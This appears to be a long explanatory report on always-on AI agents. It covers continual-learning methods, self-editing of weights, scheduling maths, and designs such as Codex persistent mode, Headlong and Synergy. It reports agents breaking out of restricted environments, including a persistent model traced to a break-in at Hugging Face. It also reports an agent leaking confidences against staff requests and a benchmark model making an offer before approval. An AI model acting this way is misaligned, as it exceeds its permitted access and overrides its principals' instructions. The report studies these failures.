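The first task trains the model to give ordinary client emails a score of 1. Both weights start at zero, and training ends with a = 1 and b = 0. The second task contains only receipts, which should score 0 but currently score 1. Changing either weight has the same effect on a receipt's score, so training lowers both by the same amount and stops at a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. Receipts now score 0, but the score for ordinary emails has fallen to 0.5.

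The model could have solved both tasks perfectly with a = 1 and b = −1. Training missed this solution because nothing in the second task kept a at 1. Mixing some old emails into the new training data would help keep it there. But the amount of stored data would then grow with the number of tasks, as Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*.

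Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation, makes it costly to change the weights that matter to the old task. While the model learns the new task, training minimises

L = L_new + (λ/2) × Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here L_new is the error on the new task, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ_i* is its value at the end of the old task. F_i measures how strongly the old task depends on that weight. It comes from the Fisher information, which approximates how sharply the old task's error rises when the weight moves. λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to the old task.

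In the example, ordinary emails depend on a but not on b. F is therefore positive for a and zero for b, so a stays at 1 and b is free to move to −1. A penalty that treats both weights alike would give a worse result:

| Method used while learning receipts | a | b | Ordinary email, should score 1 | Receipt, should score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Equal penalty on both weights | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
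| Elastic weight consolidation | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The middle row takes (a + b)² as the error on receipts and (a − 1)² + b² as the penalty.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a network to read handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Without a penalty, the network forgot the earlier tasks, and with an equal penalty it couldn't learn the later ones properly. With elastic weight consolidation, it remembered the earlier tasks and learned the later ones. They also trained a network on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game up to one point for human-level play. Its total stayed below one point with ordinary training, but it learned several games with elastic weight consolidation.

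Few weights in a large network are as easy to separate as a and b. Each new task adds to the weights the method has to protect, which leaves less freedom to learn the next one. The method also needs to know when one task ends and another begins. In the Atari experiment, a separate part of the program inferred which game was running, but an assistant's work has no such clear boundaries. Protecting old knowledge is a mistake when that knowledge is out of date, for example if the client starts using ordinary emails for advertising.

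### Loss of plasticity

Even if forgetting did no harm, long training could still fail because a network may gradually lose its ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this with a long series of equally difficult tasks in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024).

The experiment used photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, paired to give about half a million possible tasks. In one task the network might have to tell cats from houses, and in the next, stop signs from school buses. For each pair, the network trained on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and was then tested on 200 others. Later pairs were no harder on average, so falling scores meant the network was learning less well.

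On the early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did only slightly better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and with some training settings it did worse. The researchers found similar declines with many kinds of networks and learning methods.

In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning. The ground stayed the same. The robot improved for about three million steps, but then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. Learning can therefore break down even when the task never changes, because the robot's own behaviour keeps changing the data it learns from.

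Many units in the networks had become dormant, meaning they almost never responded to any input. The remaining units had become more alike, and the weights had often grown large. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to ordinary training. Occasionally, the program picks a unit that contributes little and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. In one layer of 512 units, the method replaced about one unit every 200 training steps.

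Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn throughout the tests. A penalty on large weights also helped considerably. The remedy takes little computation, but the experiments used small networks because a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much. Dohare and colleagues also note that the loss of learning ability may not appear over a small number of tasks. Their result is a reason for caution about training the same weights for years, but it doesn't show that the language models of 2026 lose their ability to learn.

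### Changing fewer weights

A common way to limit forgetting in language models is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, a full update changes 25 million numbers. LoRA instead trains two thin tables, perhaps 5,000 by 16 and 16 by 5,000, and adds their product to the original. Together they contain 160,000 numbers, or 0.64% as many. This restriction also limits what the model can learn, as the title of *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) indicates.

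Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to protect old knowledge by choosing more carefully which weights to change. They used a model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced part of one layer with a table of a million memory slots. Each token uses only a tiny fraction of the slots. When new material arrives, the program gives each slot the score

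(its share of all lookups for the new material) × log(1,001 / (n + 1))

where n is the number of batches, out of 1,000 batches of general text, that also used the slot. A slot that every batch used scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. A slot that only nine batches used has its share multiplied by 4.6. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots, which are the ones that the new material uses and general text mostly doesn't.

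The model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, changing at most 500 slots at a time. Afterwards, its score on a separate set of general questions had fallen by 11%, compared with 71% with LoRA and 89% with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. It learned the new facts at least as well as with the other methods.

This is a large reduction in forgetting, but 1,000 facts is little compared with what an agent would have to learn over months of work. The test also didn't cover skills, such as negotiating with suppliers, and the method needs a model with memory slots, which most models don't have.

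*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that came closer to an agent that learns on the job. An eight-billion-parameter model went through 100 scenarios in which another AI tried to persuade it to break the rules in its instructions. The attacker adapted as the model improved. The model met each scenario only once, but the system stored its attempts and reused them for several updates to a LoRA adapter. The model followed the rules 27.2% of the time before training and 75.2% afterwards. When the researchers put earlier examples in the prompt instead of training the model, it followed the rules only 24.1% of the time.

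The weight updates also caused half as much forgetting of earlier scenarios as the examples in the prompt did. But an automatic check graded every attempt, and all 100 scenarios used the same skill, so the experiment, like Cursor, had clear feedback and a narrow task, though it needed far less data. Its forgetting score didn't cover the model's other abilities.

### A model that edits its own weights

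In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed the usual training procedure. They gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and its graded answers to practice math problems. The model could write programs that changed the weights, then compare the original and edited versions on the same problems. It couldn't use the automatic methods that normally calculate each change during training.

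The model often failed to stop. On one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. In an early session, the model compared its internal states between answers that finished and answers that didn't. It then slightly weakened the difference in one layer, which raised its accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. The most successful edit, from a later session, added 0.5 to one kind of setting in many layers. Accuracy on 490 problems that the model hadn't seen rose from 57.2% to 63.8%, and fewer answers ran out of tokens.

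In these later sessions, a program tested each edit on a reserved set of problems before the model could submit it. In the first eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew the others. Smaller models did much worse with the same tools. The version with nine billion weights submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

The researchers also damaged a copy of the large model so badly that it solved none of the problems. The undamaged model found the corrupted part and repaired the copy well enough to solve 33% of them, compared with 58.5% for the original. An always-on agent might one day use this ability to repair faults in its own software.

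The 6.6-point gain doesn't show that a model can learn over months, because every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. The gain also seems to come largely from the model finishing more answers, not from new mathematical knowledge. Fan and colleagues suggest that the next session could start from an improved model, but they haven't yet shown this.

### Whether the weights have to change

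Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a co-author of the study on plasticity, founded Oak Lab with Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents, so an agent can hold only a rough approximation of it. The agent does best to fit that approximation to its current surroundings and refit it whenever they change. Kumar and colleagues' small electricity-price predictor, which relearned each season's pattern, is a simple example.

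Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to by watching their feet. A written reminder to watch their feet would hardly replace those years of practice. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* adds that a model learning from its context probably recombines concepts it already has. Changing the weights might let it form new ones.

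Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". In his proposed cure, the system learns a separate learning speed for each weight, so that most weights hardly change when a new example arrives. The cure also uses continual backpropagation, which regularly adds new random units. Javed doesn't think developers can simply apply these methods to an existing language model, and expects they would have to train one from scratch. Oak Lab hopes to do this within a couple of years, so for large models the cure is still a research plan.

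The best counterargument is that a frozen model mostly lacks information about its particular job, which documents can supply. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) explains that changing what the harness stores takes few resources. Developers can improve the model's general abilities with each new release, and the new model can read the old one's notes. If an agent adds 1,000 tokens a day that must stay in its context window, half of a million-token window lasts 500 days. By then, several new models will probably have been released, and some may have larger windows or be able to shorten the notes.

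*Learning on the Job* (2026) provides some evidence for this view. An agent with frozen weights stored verdicts on its work and later corrections in an external memory. With the model Mistral Large, it succeeded 2.6 times as often as a version that could only search a fixed set of documents. Across the experiments, the method also solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods, mainly on one model with eight billion weights, and found that none was best overall. The methods included ACE's playbooks and several ways of training weights. One of these, self-distillation, trains the model on new material while keeping it close to its previous version.

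| What the model had to cope with | Changing notes or prompts | Changing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated subjects in turn | Learned quickly, then lost much of the gain in the next subject | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting score in all three |
| Facts that changed on Wikipedia | Learned the most new facts, but did worse on unchanged ones | Self-distillation also damaged unchanged facts; one form of reinforcement learning did better |
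| Predicting share prices from company reports | Did poorly on later years | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years |
| Three dependent steps in an email program | Success rose from 32.4% to 46.5% | Success rose from 0% to 40.0% |

The last row can't show which approach is better, because the playbook helped a model with 32 billion weights, while the weight training used a model with eight billion and trained it on a stronger agent's successful attempts. The Wikipedia results also show that a method can preserve too much, since self-distillation pulled the model back towards what it had learned earlier when some of that needed to change.

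Sutton and Javed's case would be weaker if agents with frozen weights kept improving at the same job for years, including at skills that are hard to put into words, or if their own methods failed to learn from a single stream in a large model. The case for notes would be weaker if agents stopped improving as their notes accumulated, while agents that trained on the same experience kept getting better. The experiment by Fallah and colleagues is a small example of this, but it used a model that was small by current standards, and stronger models such as Fable 5 make much better use of notes.

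The two sides disagree partly about timing. Each new model release also changes the weights, and a developer who shortened the interval between releases from months to hours would have something like Cursor's system. The harder question is whether each agent needs its own weights. The interviewer suggested that a model could keep common skills in shared weights and personal matters in its context. Javed agreed that the context can hold some of what an agent learns, but insisted that the weights must still be able to change.

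### Checking and serving a model that keeps changing

Personal weights would make an agent more expensive to run. A server normally processes requests from many users together, so it can load the shared weights once for the whole group. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that separate weights for each user undermine this. At two bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion weights needs 54 GB. Ten thousand personal copies would need 540 TB, and the server would have to load a different copy whenever another user's agent became active.

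LoRA reduces the problem. If each agent's personal addition is 0.64% of the model's size, it takes up about 0.35 GB, and 10,000 of them take up 3.5 TB. The server can still share the main weights among the agents. But the additions limit what each agent can learn, so they may not be enough for the new concepts that Sutton and Javed have in mind.

Changing the weights also makes the stored keys and values of earlier text out of date, so after an update the server should process an agent's history again instead of reusing them. At Anthropic's prices, processing the history again costs ten times as much as reusing it. Updating an agent's weights every night would add this extra cost each morning, unless the agent started the day with a short summary.

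Testing updates to personal agents could cost more than running the agents. With a five-hour cycle, Cursor produces at most about five versions of Composer a day, and all its users share the cost of testing them. If one full set of tests costs $100, testing five shared versions costs $500 a day, while testing 10,000 personal agents that each update once a day costs $1 million a day. General tests would also miss many personal failures, such as an assistant forgetting that its owner never wants to share a certain client's address.

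Fan and colleagues recommend that whenever a model makes a new version of itself, a person approve that version after tests of its safety and abilities. A company could do this for a few shared versions, but an owner who had to approve a new version every morning would probably stop reading the test results.

A bad update is easy to reverse if someone notices it the same day and has kept the previous weights. Later on, restoring those weights also removes everything the agent has learned since, just as restoring a backup of its notes would remove any newer notes. An owner can delete one false note without touching the others, but ordinary training spreads each lesson over many weights, so a single lesson is hard to remove. Fan and colleagues' model makes edits that are easier to trace because each is a short program that people can read and reverse, though a later edit may depend on an earlier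 one.

Personal weights also tie an agent to one model. When a better model comes out, the owner can give it the old agent's notes immediately. But changes to the old model's weights generally won't work in the new one, so the new model would have to learn the same lessons again from stored records, if the owner has kept them.

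## Dividing time between goals: Tileworld, Codex and Headlong

An always-on agent has to decide what to work on next, which a task-bounded agent rarely does because its user has already chosen the task. An always-on agent may have a supplier waiting for a reply, a report due on Friday and a messy folder that nobody has asked it to tidy. While it deals with one of these, the others may become more urgent or stop mattering.

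### When to reconsider a plan

AI researchers studied this problem long before language models, in a simulated world called Tileworld. An agent earns points by pushing tiles across a grid into holes. The holes appear at random, each with its own score, and vanish after a while. The world keeps changing while the agent thinks, so a hole may be gone by the time the agent has worked out the best route to it.

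*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compares two kinds of agent in a simplified Tileworld. A bold agent carries out its whole plan before it reconsiders its goals, while a cautious one reconsiders at every opportunity. The researchers varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and measured what share of the available points each agent earned. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time confirming plans that were still good. They did worse when it changed quickly, because they kept heading for holes that had vanished and ignored new ones nearby. Agents also did better if they reconsidered in response to particular events, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for.

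A mailbox assistant that has to check for new messages faces a similar choice. Suppose it checks every k hours and each check costs c. Important messages arrive at a rate of m per hour, and every hour's delay in dealing with one costs d. A message waits half an interval on average, so the total cost per hour is

c/k + m × d × k/2

which is lowest when

k = √(2c / (m × d))

If each check costs 12.5 cents, as assumed earlier, one important message arrives a day, and delay costs $1 an hour, the best interval between checks is about 2.4 hours. If delay costs $25 an hour, the best interval is about half an hour. Muse's half-hourly checks and Duet's much rarer ones could therefore both be right for different owners. The best interval shrinks with the square root of the number of important messages, so four times as many messages only halve it.

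### What further thought is worth

By the early 1990s, researchers had a general rule for such choices. An agent should keep thinking only while the expected improvement in its decision outweighs what it loses by delaying. Under this rule, thinking that can't change the decision has no value.

Suppose the furniture workshop's agent is comparing sawmills before it orders oak. Another ten minutes of searching has a 20% chance of finding the same boards for $30 less, so the expected gain is $6. If a ten-minute delay costs the workshop $2, the agent should keep searching. Once it has tried the obvious sellers, the chance may drop to 5%. The expected gain would then be $1.50, less than the cost of the delay, so the agent should place the order.

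A language model thinks by writing tokens, which makes the delay easy to measure. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 50 tasks in which the situation keeps changing, such as winning a live auction, booking a cinema seat before it sells out, or steering a snake towards apples. The tasks were run with three clocks. One stopped while the model was thinking, one followed real time, and one advanced one second for every 64 tokens the model wrote, regardless of server speed. With the third clock, a model that reasons for 640 tokens acts ten seconds late.

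| Model, at high reasoning effort | World paused | 64 tokens per second | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 34% | 24% |

Slow servers therefore explain only part of the drop. When the world was paused, more reasoning helped all six models compared in this way, but it had mixed effects once time was running. Speed alone wasn't enough either, since the model Jev 1.13 responded in under a second but succeeded in all three attempts on only 8% of the tasks. None of the 12 models tested in real time succeeded more than 44% of the time.

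People won 72% of the games, while the best agent won 32%. On the web tasks, people scored only 7% and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, perhaps because people needed longer to read the unfamiliar rules. So the agents' slowness hurts them most when the situation changes every second. A mailbox rarely changes that fast, and most emails can wait a minute while an agent reasons.

One remedy is to run fast and slow reasoning at the same time. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) describes AgileThinker, an agent that uses brief reasoning to react quickly and longer reasoning to plan. It did better than agents that used only one kind of reasoning as the games became harder and the time shorter.

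### Which job to do first

An agent with several jobs also has to put them in order. Suppose job A costs $6 for every hour until it is finished and takes three hours, while job B costs $4 an hour and takes one. A looks more urgent, but doing B first is cheaper:

| Order | Cost of waiting for A | Cost of waiting for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then A | 4 hours × $6 = $24 | 1 hour × $4 = $4 | $28 |
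| A, then B | 3 hours × $6 = $18 | 4 hours × $4 = $16 | $34 |

Doing A first delays B by three hours, which costs $12, while doing B first delays A by one hour, which costs $6. The agent should rank jobs by their hourly cost of delay divided by their duration in hours, highest first. This ratio is 4 for B and 2 for A. The rule works for a list of any length, because whenever two neighbouring jobs are in the wrong order, swapping them lowers the total cost.

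The rule assumes the harm from waiting grows steadily. If A is a bid that the workshop has to submit within three hours, A has to go first, because a bid that arrives an hour late may be worthless.

The order matters more when the agent is busy. Suppose jobs arrive at random, their lengths vary at random, and the agent can finish ten an hour on average. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time from a job's arrival to its completion is

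1 / (jobs finished per hour − jobs arriving per hour)

The average is one hour with nine arrivals an hour and ten hours with 9.9, although the agent has only 10% more to do. The agent can't save idle time for a later rush, and when it is busy 99% of the time, it has almost no slack to clear a backlog. Turning down one job in eleven would bring the average back to one hour.

An agent that gives itself work can overload itself in the same way. Suppose an agent can handle ten jobs an hour, nine come from outside, and one finished job in ten leads it to set itself another. Those extra jobs lead to more, so the total is 9 / (1 − 0.1), or ten an hour. That equals the agent's capacity, and in this model the backlog grows without limit. Self-assigned work is safe if the agent does it only when idle and sets it aside whenever a request arrives.

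Software has an advantage over a clerk because the harness can start a second copy of the agent when the first is busy. But each copy costs money, and two copies may interfere with each other's work, as Sumner's did at first. Jobs that need approval also queue for the owner's attention, and running more copies only makes that queue longer.

### What the agent has to guess

These formulas take the value of each job, its duration and the rate of future arrivals as known. Every hole in Tileworld has a score, but emails don't come with one, and a client who writes "whenever you get a chance" may matter more than a salesperson who writes "urgent". Kumar and colleagues propose average reward under limited computation as a goal for the whole of an agent's work, but this doesn't specify how much reward is lost by delaying a particular email by an hour.

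Language models have also been poor at predicting how long their own work will take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) reports that, before multi-step tasks with tools, models overestimated the time by a factor of five to ten. Their estimates afterwards were even less accurate. The tests included GPT-4o, which is now old, and newer models may do better.

If an agent overestimates every duration tenfold, it still ranks its jobs in the same order, because all the ratios shrink by the same factor. But uneven errors can change the ranking. If it overestimates job A fivefold and job B tenfold, it expects them to take 15 and 10 hours, both ratios come to 0.4, and it has no reason to prefer B. Uniform errors matter too when there is a deadline. An agent that expects a 20-minute job to take at least 100 minutes may refuse to start it an hour before the deadline. The harness can help by recording how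 long each kind of job took and giving the agent those figures.

An agent that sleeps also has to notice how much time has passed. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested this by resuming conversations after a break, sometimes after the date of an event the user had mentioned. Four reasoning models generally looked up the time when they needed it. They consulted a clock in 157 of 168 replies when the user's message gave no date, but in only 30 of 168 when it did. A fifth model consulted the clock in only 1 of 42 replies to messages without a date.

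Agents that know the time can still use it poorly. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) had models negotiate with each other for four to six minutes. Some saw a countdown at every turn, while others learned the time limit only at the start and had to track the time themselves. As the title indicates, the models adapted unreliably to the deadlines. *AgentTime* (2026), which studies whether agents can work for a requested length of time, cites earlier research showing that agents keep failing even when they have timestamps.

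Future arrivals may be the easiest of the three to estimate, because the agent has a record of past messages. It can count how many usually arrive on a Monday morning and set aside time for them, but it can't predict when a supplier will go bankrupt.

### Codex's persistent mode

Even perfect estimates would only help an agent prioritize the jobs it already has. An always-on agent may also look for new jobs, and two designs from August 2026 differ greatly in how much freedom they give it to do so.

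On 27 August, Wired reported that OpenAI was adding a "persistent mode" to Codex, its coding agent. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI开始自己“找活干”？* (2026), which summarises the report, the setting appears in the menu where users choose how much computing power the model may use for reasoning. With the existing settings, Codex stops after minutes or hours, even if the task isn't finished. In persistent mode, it keeps working until someone puts it to sleep.

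Codex also has Goals, which keep it working towards a particular outcome over many turns. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* explains that a Goal includes a completion condition, so the user still decides when the work ends. Persistent mode has no such end point, and Codex is supposed to look for useful follow-ups of its own after it answers a request.

OpenAI put the instructions for this in Codex's public code. Miranda (2026), in *OpenAI desarrolla una IA que trabaja sola durante días enteros*, quotes the central rule, which is that Codex should prefer to close a known loose end or check that a change has worked, and shouldn't invent unrelated work. It may use what it knows about the user to choose between follow-ups, but not to infer new permissions. It needs approval before it changes anything outside the user's own system. It can message the user without being asked, but should do so sparingly.

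*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026), a blog post about these instructions, illustrates them with an invented example. Codex repairs a faulty test and then waits for the project's automatic checks to run. Before sleeping, it writes down its goal, the current status, what would count as finished, and when to look again. Two minutes later the checks are still running, so it goes back to sleep without sending a message. Later a check fails. Codex reads the logs, finds that a network fault caused the failure, and waits longer before looking again. When everything has passed, it tells the user, mentions two similar weaknesses in the same file, and asks whether to repair them, because the user requested only one repair.

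While work is active, Codex is meant to check every one to three minutes, and less often when progress is slow. At 12.5 cents per check, checking every two minutes costs $90 a day. If Codex doubled the interval after each check that found nothing, it would check nine times in the first day and spend about $1.13, but by the end of the day it could go many hours without noticing a change. Codex is therefore instructed to use an existing notification in preference to repeated checks. It is also forbidden to end a monitoring job by itself, so a forgotten request to "keep an eye on this" could cost money indefinitely.

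Persistence can also be dangerous when a goal is out of reach. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI traced a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI took the model offline. It also acknowledged that its agents sometimes respond to an impossible task with methods nobody intended, such as trying to break out of their restricted environment. A bold agent in Tileworld that keeps heading for a vanished hole wastes only its own time, but an agent with access to real computers can harm others if it keeps trying.

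OpenAI confirmed to Wired that it was testing persistent mode but said it had no immediate plans to release it. Early in September, Codex's requests to OpenAI's servers still marked the setting as disabled, according to *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI*. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI开发者工具升级* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's October updates for developers, lists several changes to Codex but not persistent mode. The mode was apparently still unreleased in early December, so only its instructions are public, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how well Codex follows them over weeks of work.

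### Headlong's continuous stream of thought

People have already used the other design for several weeks. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) introduces an open-source harness developed with MIT. In its main loop, a language model chooses its next thought based on its earlier ones. A thought may lead to another thought or to an action, such as running a command. Each run ends by scheduling the next, so the agent continues without needing a message or a fixed checklist.

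A message from a person enters the agent's stream of thoughts as one more observation rather than starting a new session, and the agent decides whether and when to reply. It also chooses its own interests, priorities and projects, whereas Codex is supposed to look for follow-ups to work the user has requested.

The institute's staff share an agent called Audel, which they reach through Slack, Telegram and a mobile app. Some of its unprompted work was useful. It reviewed unfinished code by two colleagues and noticed that one had hard-coded a model's name. On its first day, it sent someone a list of their eight neglected code branches, then wrote again ten minutes later to correct its count. A little more checking before the first message would have made the second unnecessary. When a colleague asked Audel to pass on a message, it declined, then read the follow-up and chose not to answer.

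Audel receives all conversations in a single stream, so it can connect what different people are working on. The single stream also makes it bad at keeping secrets, and it often tells one person what it has been doing with another, although the staff have asked it not to. The staff haven't studied what happens when two people give it conflicting instructions.

Laude Institute calls Headlong alpha research software and advises users to run it in an isolated environment. It also recommends a separate account with a spending limit, because the agent thinks around the clock. The limit protects the owner's money, but it is a crude way to divide the agent's time. If Audel spends the day's budget on its own projects by noon, it can't answer a colleague's question at three. The harness could prevent this by reserving part of the budget for incoming messages.

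These examples come from Headlong's developers, who don't report how many of Audel's unrequested messages were useful. The examples show that a current model can find worthwhile work by itself, at least in a small team of programmers who enjoy the experiment. Busy people in other jobs might be less patient with an agent that sends a count and then corrects it ten minutes later.

### Synergy's agenda

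A third approach is to give the agent an agenda of future work. In *Synergy* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), each agenda item starts at a set time or when a particular event happens. The furniture workshop's agenda might contain an item for 14 June at nine: "Check whether the oak has arrived, and write to the sawmill if it hasn't."

When an item comes due, Synergy opens a separate session for it, with its own record. The result goes to the agent's home screen or a particular conversation, or the item finishes silently. For less specific work, one recurring item starts a hidden helper called Anima, which organises what the agent knows, makes plans and sometimes contacts others. Nie and colleagues call this kind of autonomy "scheduled, explicit, and bounded". They concede that it is less dramatic than an agent that is always on, but consider it much easier to govern.

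| | Codex's persistent mode | Headlong | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent runs | Every one to three minutes, less often if work is slow | Continuously, since each run schedules the next | When an agenda item comes due |
| What it may start unasked | Follow-ups to earlier requests | Whatever it finds interesting | Agenda items, including regular maintenance |
| What limits it | Approval for changes outside the user's system | An isolated environment and a spending limit, if the user sets them up | A separate, recorded session for each item |

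The owner can read an agenda in the morning and delete an item, which is hard to do with a stream of thoughts. The program can also add up the expected durations and warn that 30 hours of work are scheduled for Thursday. But an agenda covers only what somebody has thought of in advance, and the agent still has to choose when several items come due together. The agenda's advantages are plausible but unmeasured, because Nie and colleagues tested how Synergy learns from experience, not whether its agenda helps it meet its obligations.

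### Needless activity

An agent that may act without a request can do too much or too little, and reducing one of these failures often increases the other.

An always-on agent does too much partly because it has so many chances to act unnecessarily. Suppose Codex wakes 720 times a day, only five of those occasions justify a message, and it judges each occasion correctly 99% of the time. It then sends about five useful messages and seven useless ones, because it wrongly sends a message on 1% of the 715 occasions when it should have kept quiet.

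Models may be far less accurate than that. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* cites ProAgentBench, a benchmark based on more than 28,000 real events, on which the best model correctly judged whether to offer help 64.4% of the time. At that rate, Codex would send about 255 useless messages a day and miss two of the five useful ones. Most wake-ups are probably easier to judge than the benchmark's events, since "the checks are still running" clearly doesn't justify a message. Still, the risk of such errors explains why Codex's instructions devote a paragraph to preventing repeated messages, and why waking up isn't in itself a reason to write.

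OpenAI has some experience of this problem with Pulse, a product it launched in September 2025 and withdrew nine months later. Pulse prepared a personal briefing for users while they slept. The blogger blames briefings that returned to matters users had settled weeks before, and poor judgement about when to interrupt. The blogger also argues that Pulse gave people more to read when they wanted it to do work for them. This diagnosis is the blogger's, not OpenAI's, but it fits an agent that had to produce something every morning even when there was nothing to report.

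### Missed initiative

An agent may do too little because it never learns that anything has changed. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary agent takes in information mainly while working on a task, and the task determines what it looks for. If the sawmill announces on its website that it will close for August, and no current task involves that website, the agent finds out when the September delivery doesn't arrive.

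Dou and colleagues therefore want agents to watch for changes between tasks and turn the important ones into "lifecycle tasks", which prevent problems in later work. Preparing a report is an ordinary task, while correcting a preference that affects all future reports is a lifecycle task. The agent also has to compare evidence over time. One failed login may be an accident, but five failures since a website changed its layout suggest that the agent's stored procedure is out of date.

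Watching everything would use up the agent's time and money, so it has to choose what to watch. The formula for mailbox checks applies here too. If a page changes once a year and missing the change would do the workshop little harm, the page is worth checking only every few months. The proposal describes an architecture and reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how often current agents miss such changes.

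*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of both failures. An agent spends a simulated workday in one of 60 occupations, with mail, chat, a calendar and colleagues played by another language model. It isn't assigned a task, so it has to work out what to do from the job's existing files and open conversations, and from what arrives during the day. Each turn takes 30 simulated seconds whichever model the agent uses, so a missed deadline is due to wrong priorities or bad judgment rather than a slow server.

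The 100 workdays include 566 checks, 29% of which concern something the agent must not do. In one workday, the agent schedules programmes for a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a show in which a customer has bought advertising. The agent has to update the listings and inform several colleagues, but it must not offer the customer a new slot until the sales manager has agreed. In three attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra passed every check once and offered the slot too early twice. In one of those two attempts, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the customer had already received it.

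Astra had the best results of the 11 models tested. It completed 84% of the workdays correctly in at least one of three attempts, but only 50% in all three. These figures probably understate how well it would do on an average workday, because the researchers kept only workdays that at least one of four models had failed during development.

Greater reasoning effort cut the models' failures by 30% on checks that required an action, but by only 10% on checks that forbade one. Progress in general ability may not close this gap by itself. Models' scores on Epoch AI's general index correlated strongly with their performance on most checks (0.87), but only weakly with how well they kept confidences (0.30). This matches the experience with Audel, which finds useful work but also gives away secrets.

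People find this hard too. Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals do the same workdays, and the average agent did better than them on everything except discretion and fairness. A company that hands such work to an agent may therefore get no more indiscretions per day than before. But an agent can send far more messages than a person, so the same error rate could lead to many more premature promises.

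Outside a simulation, an owner notices a pointless message at once but may never learn that the agent failed to mention a supplier's closure. If developers rely on complaints, they will make agents quieter without seeing what the agents then fail to mention. CoworkerBench can count missed actions because its designers decided beforehand what a good colleague would do on the simulated day. An owner could get a rough count by reviewing 20 of the agent's silent wake-ups each week, though that takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save.
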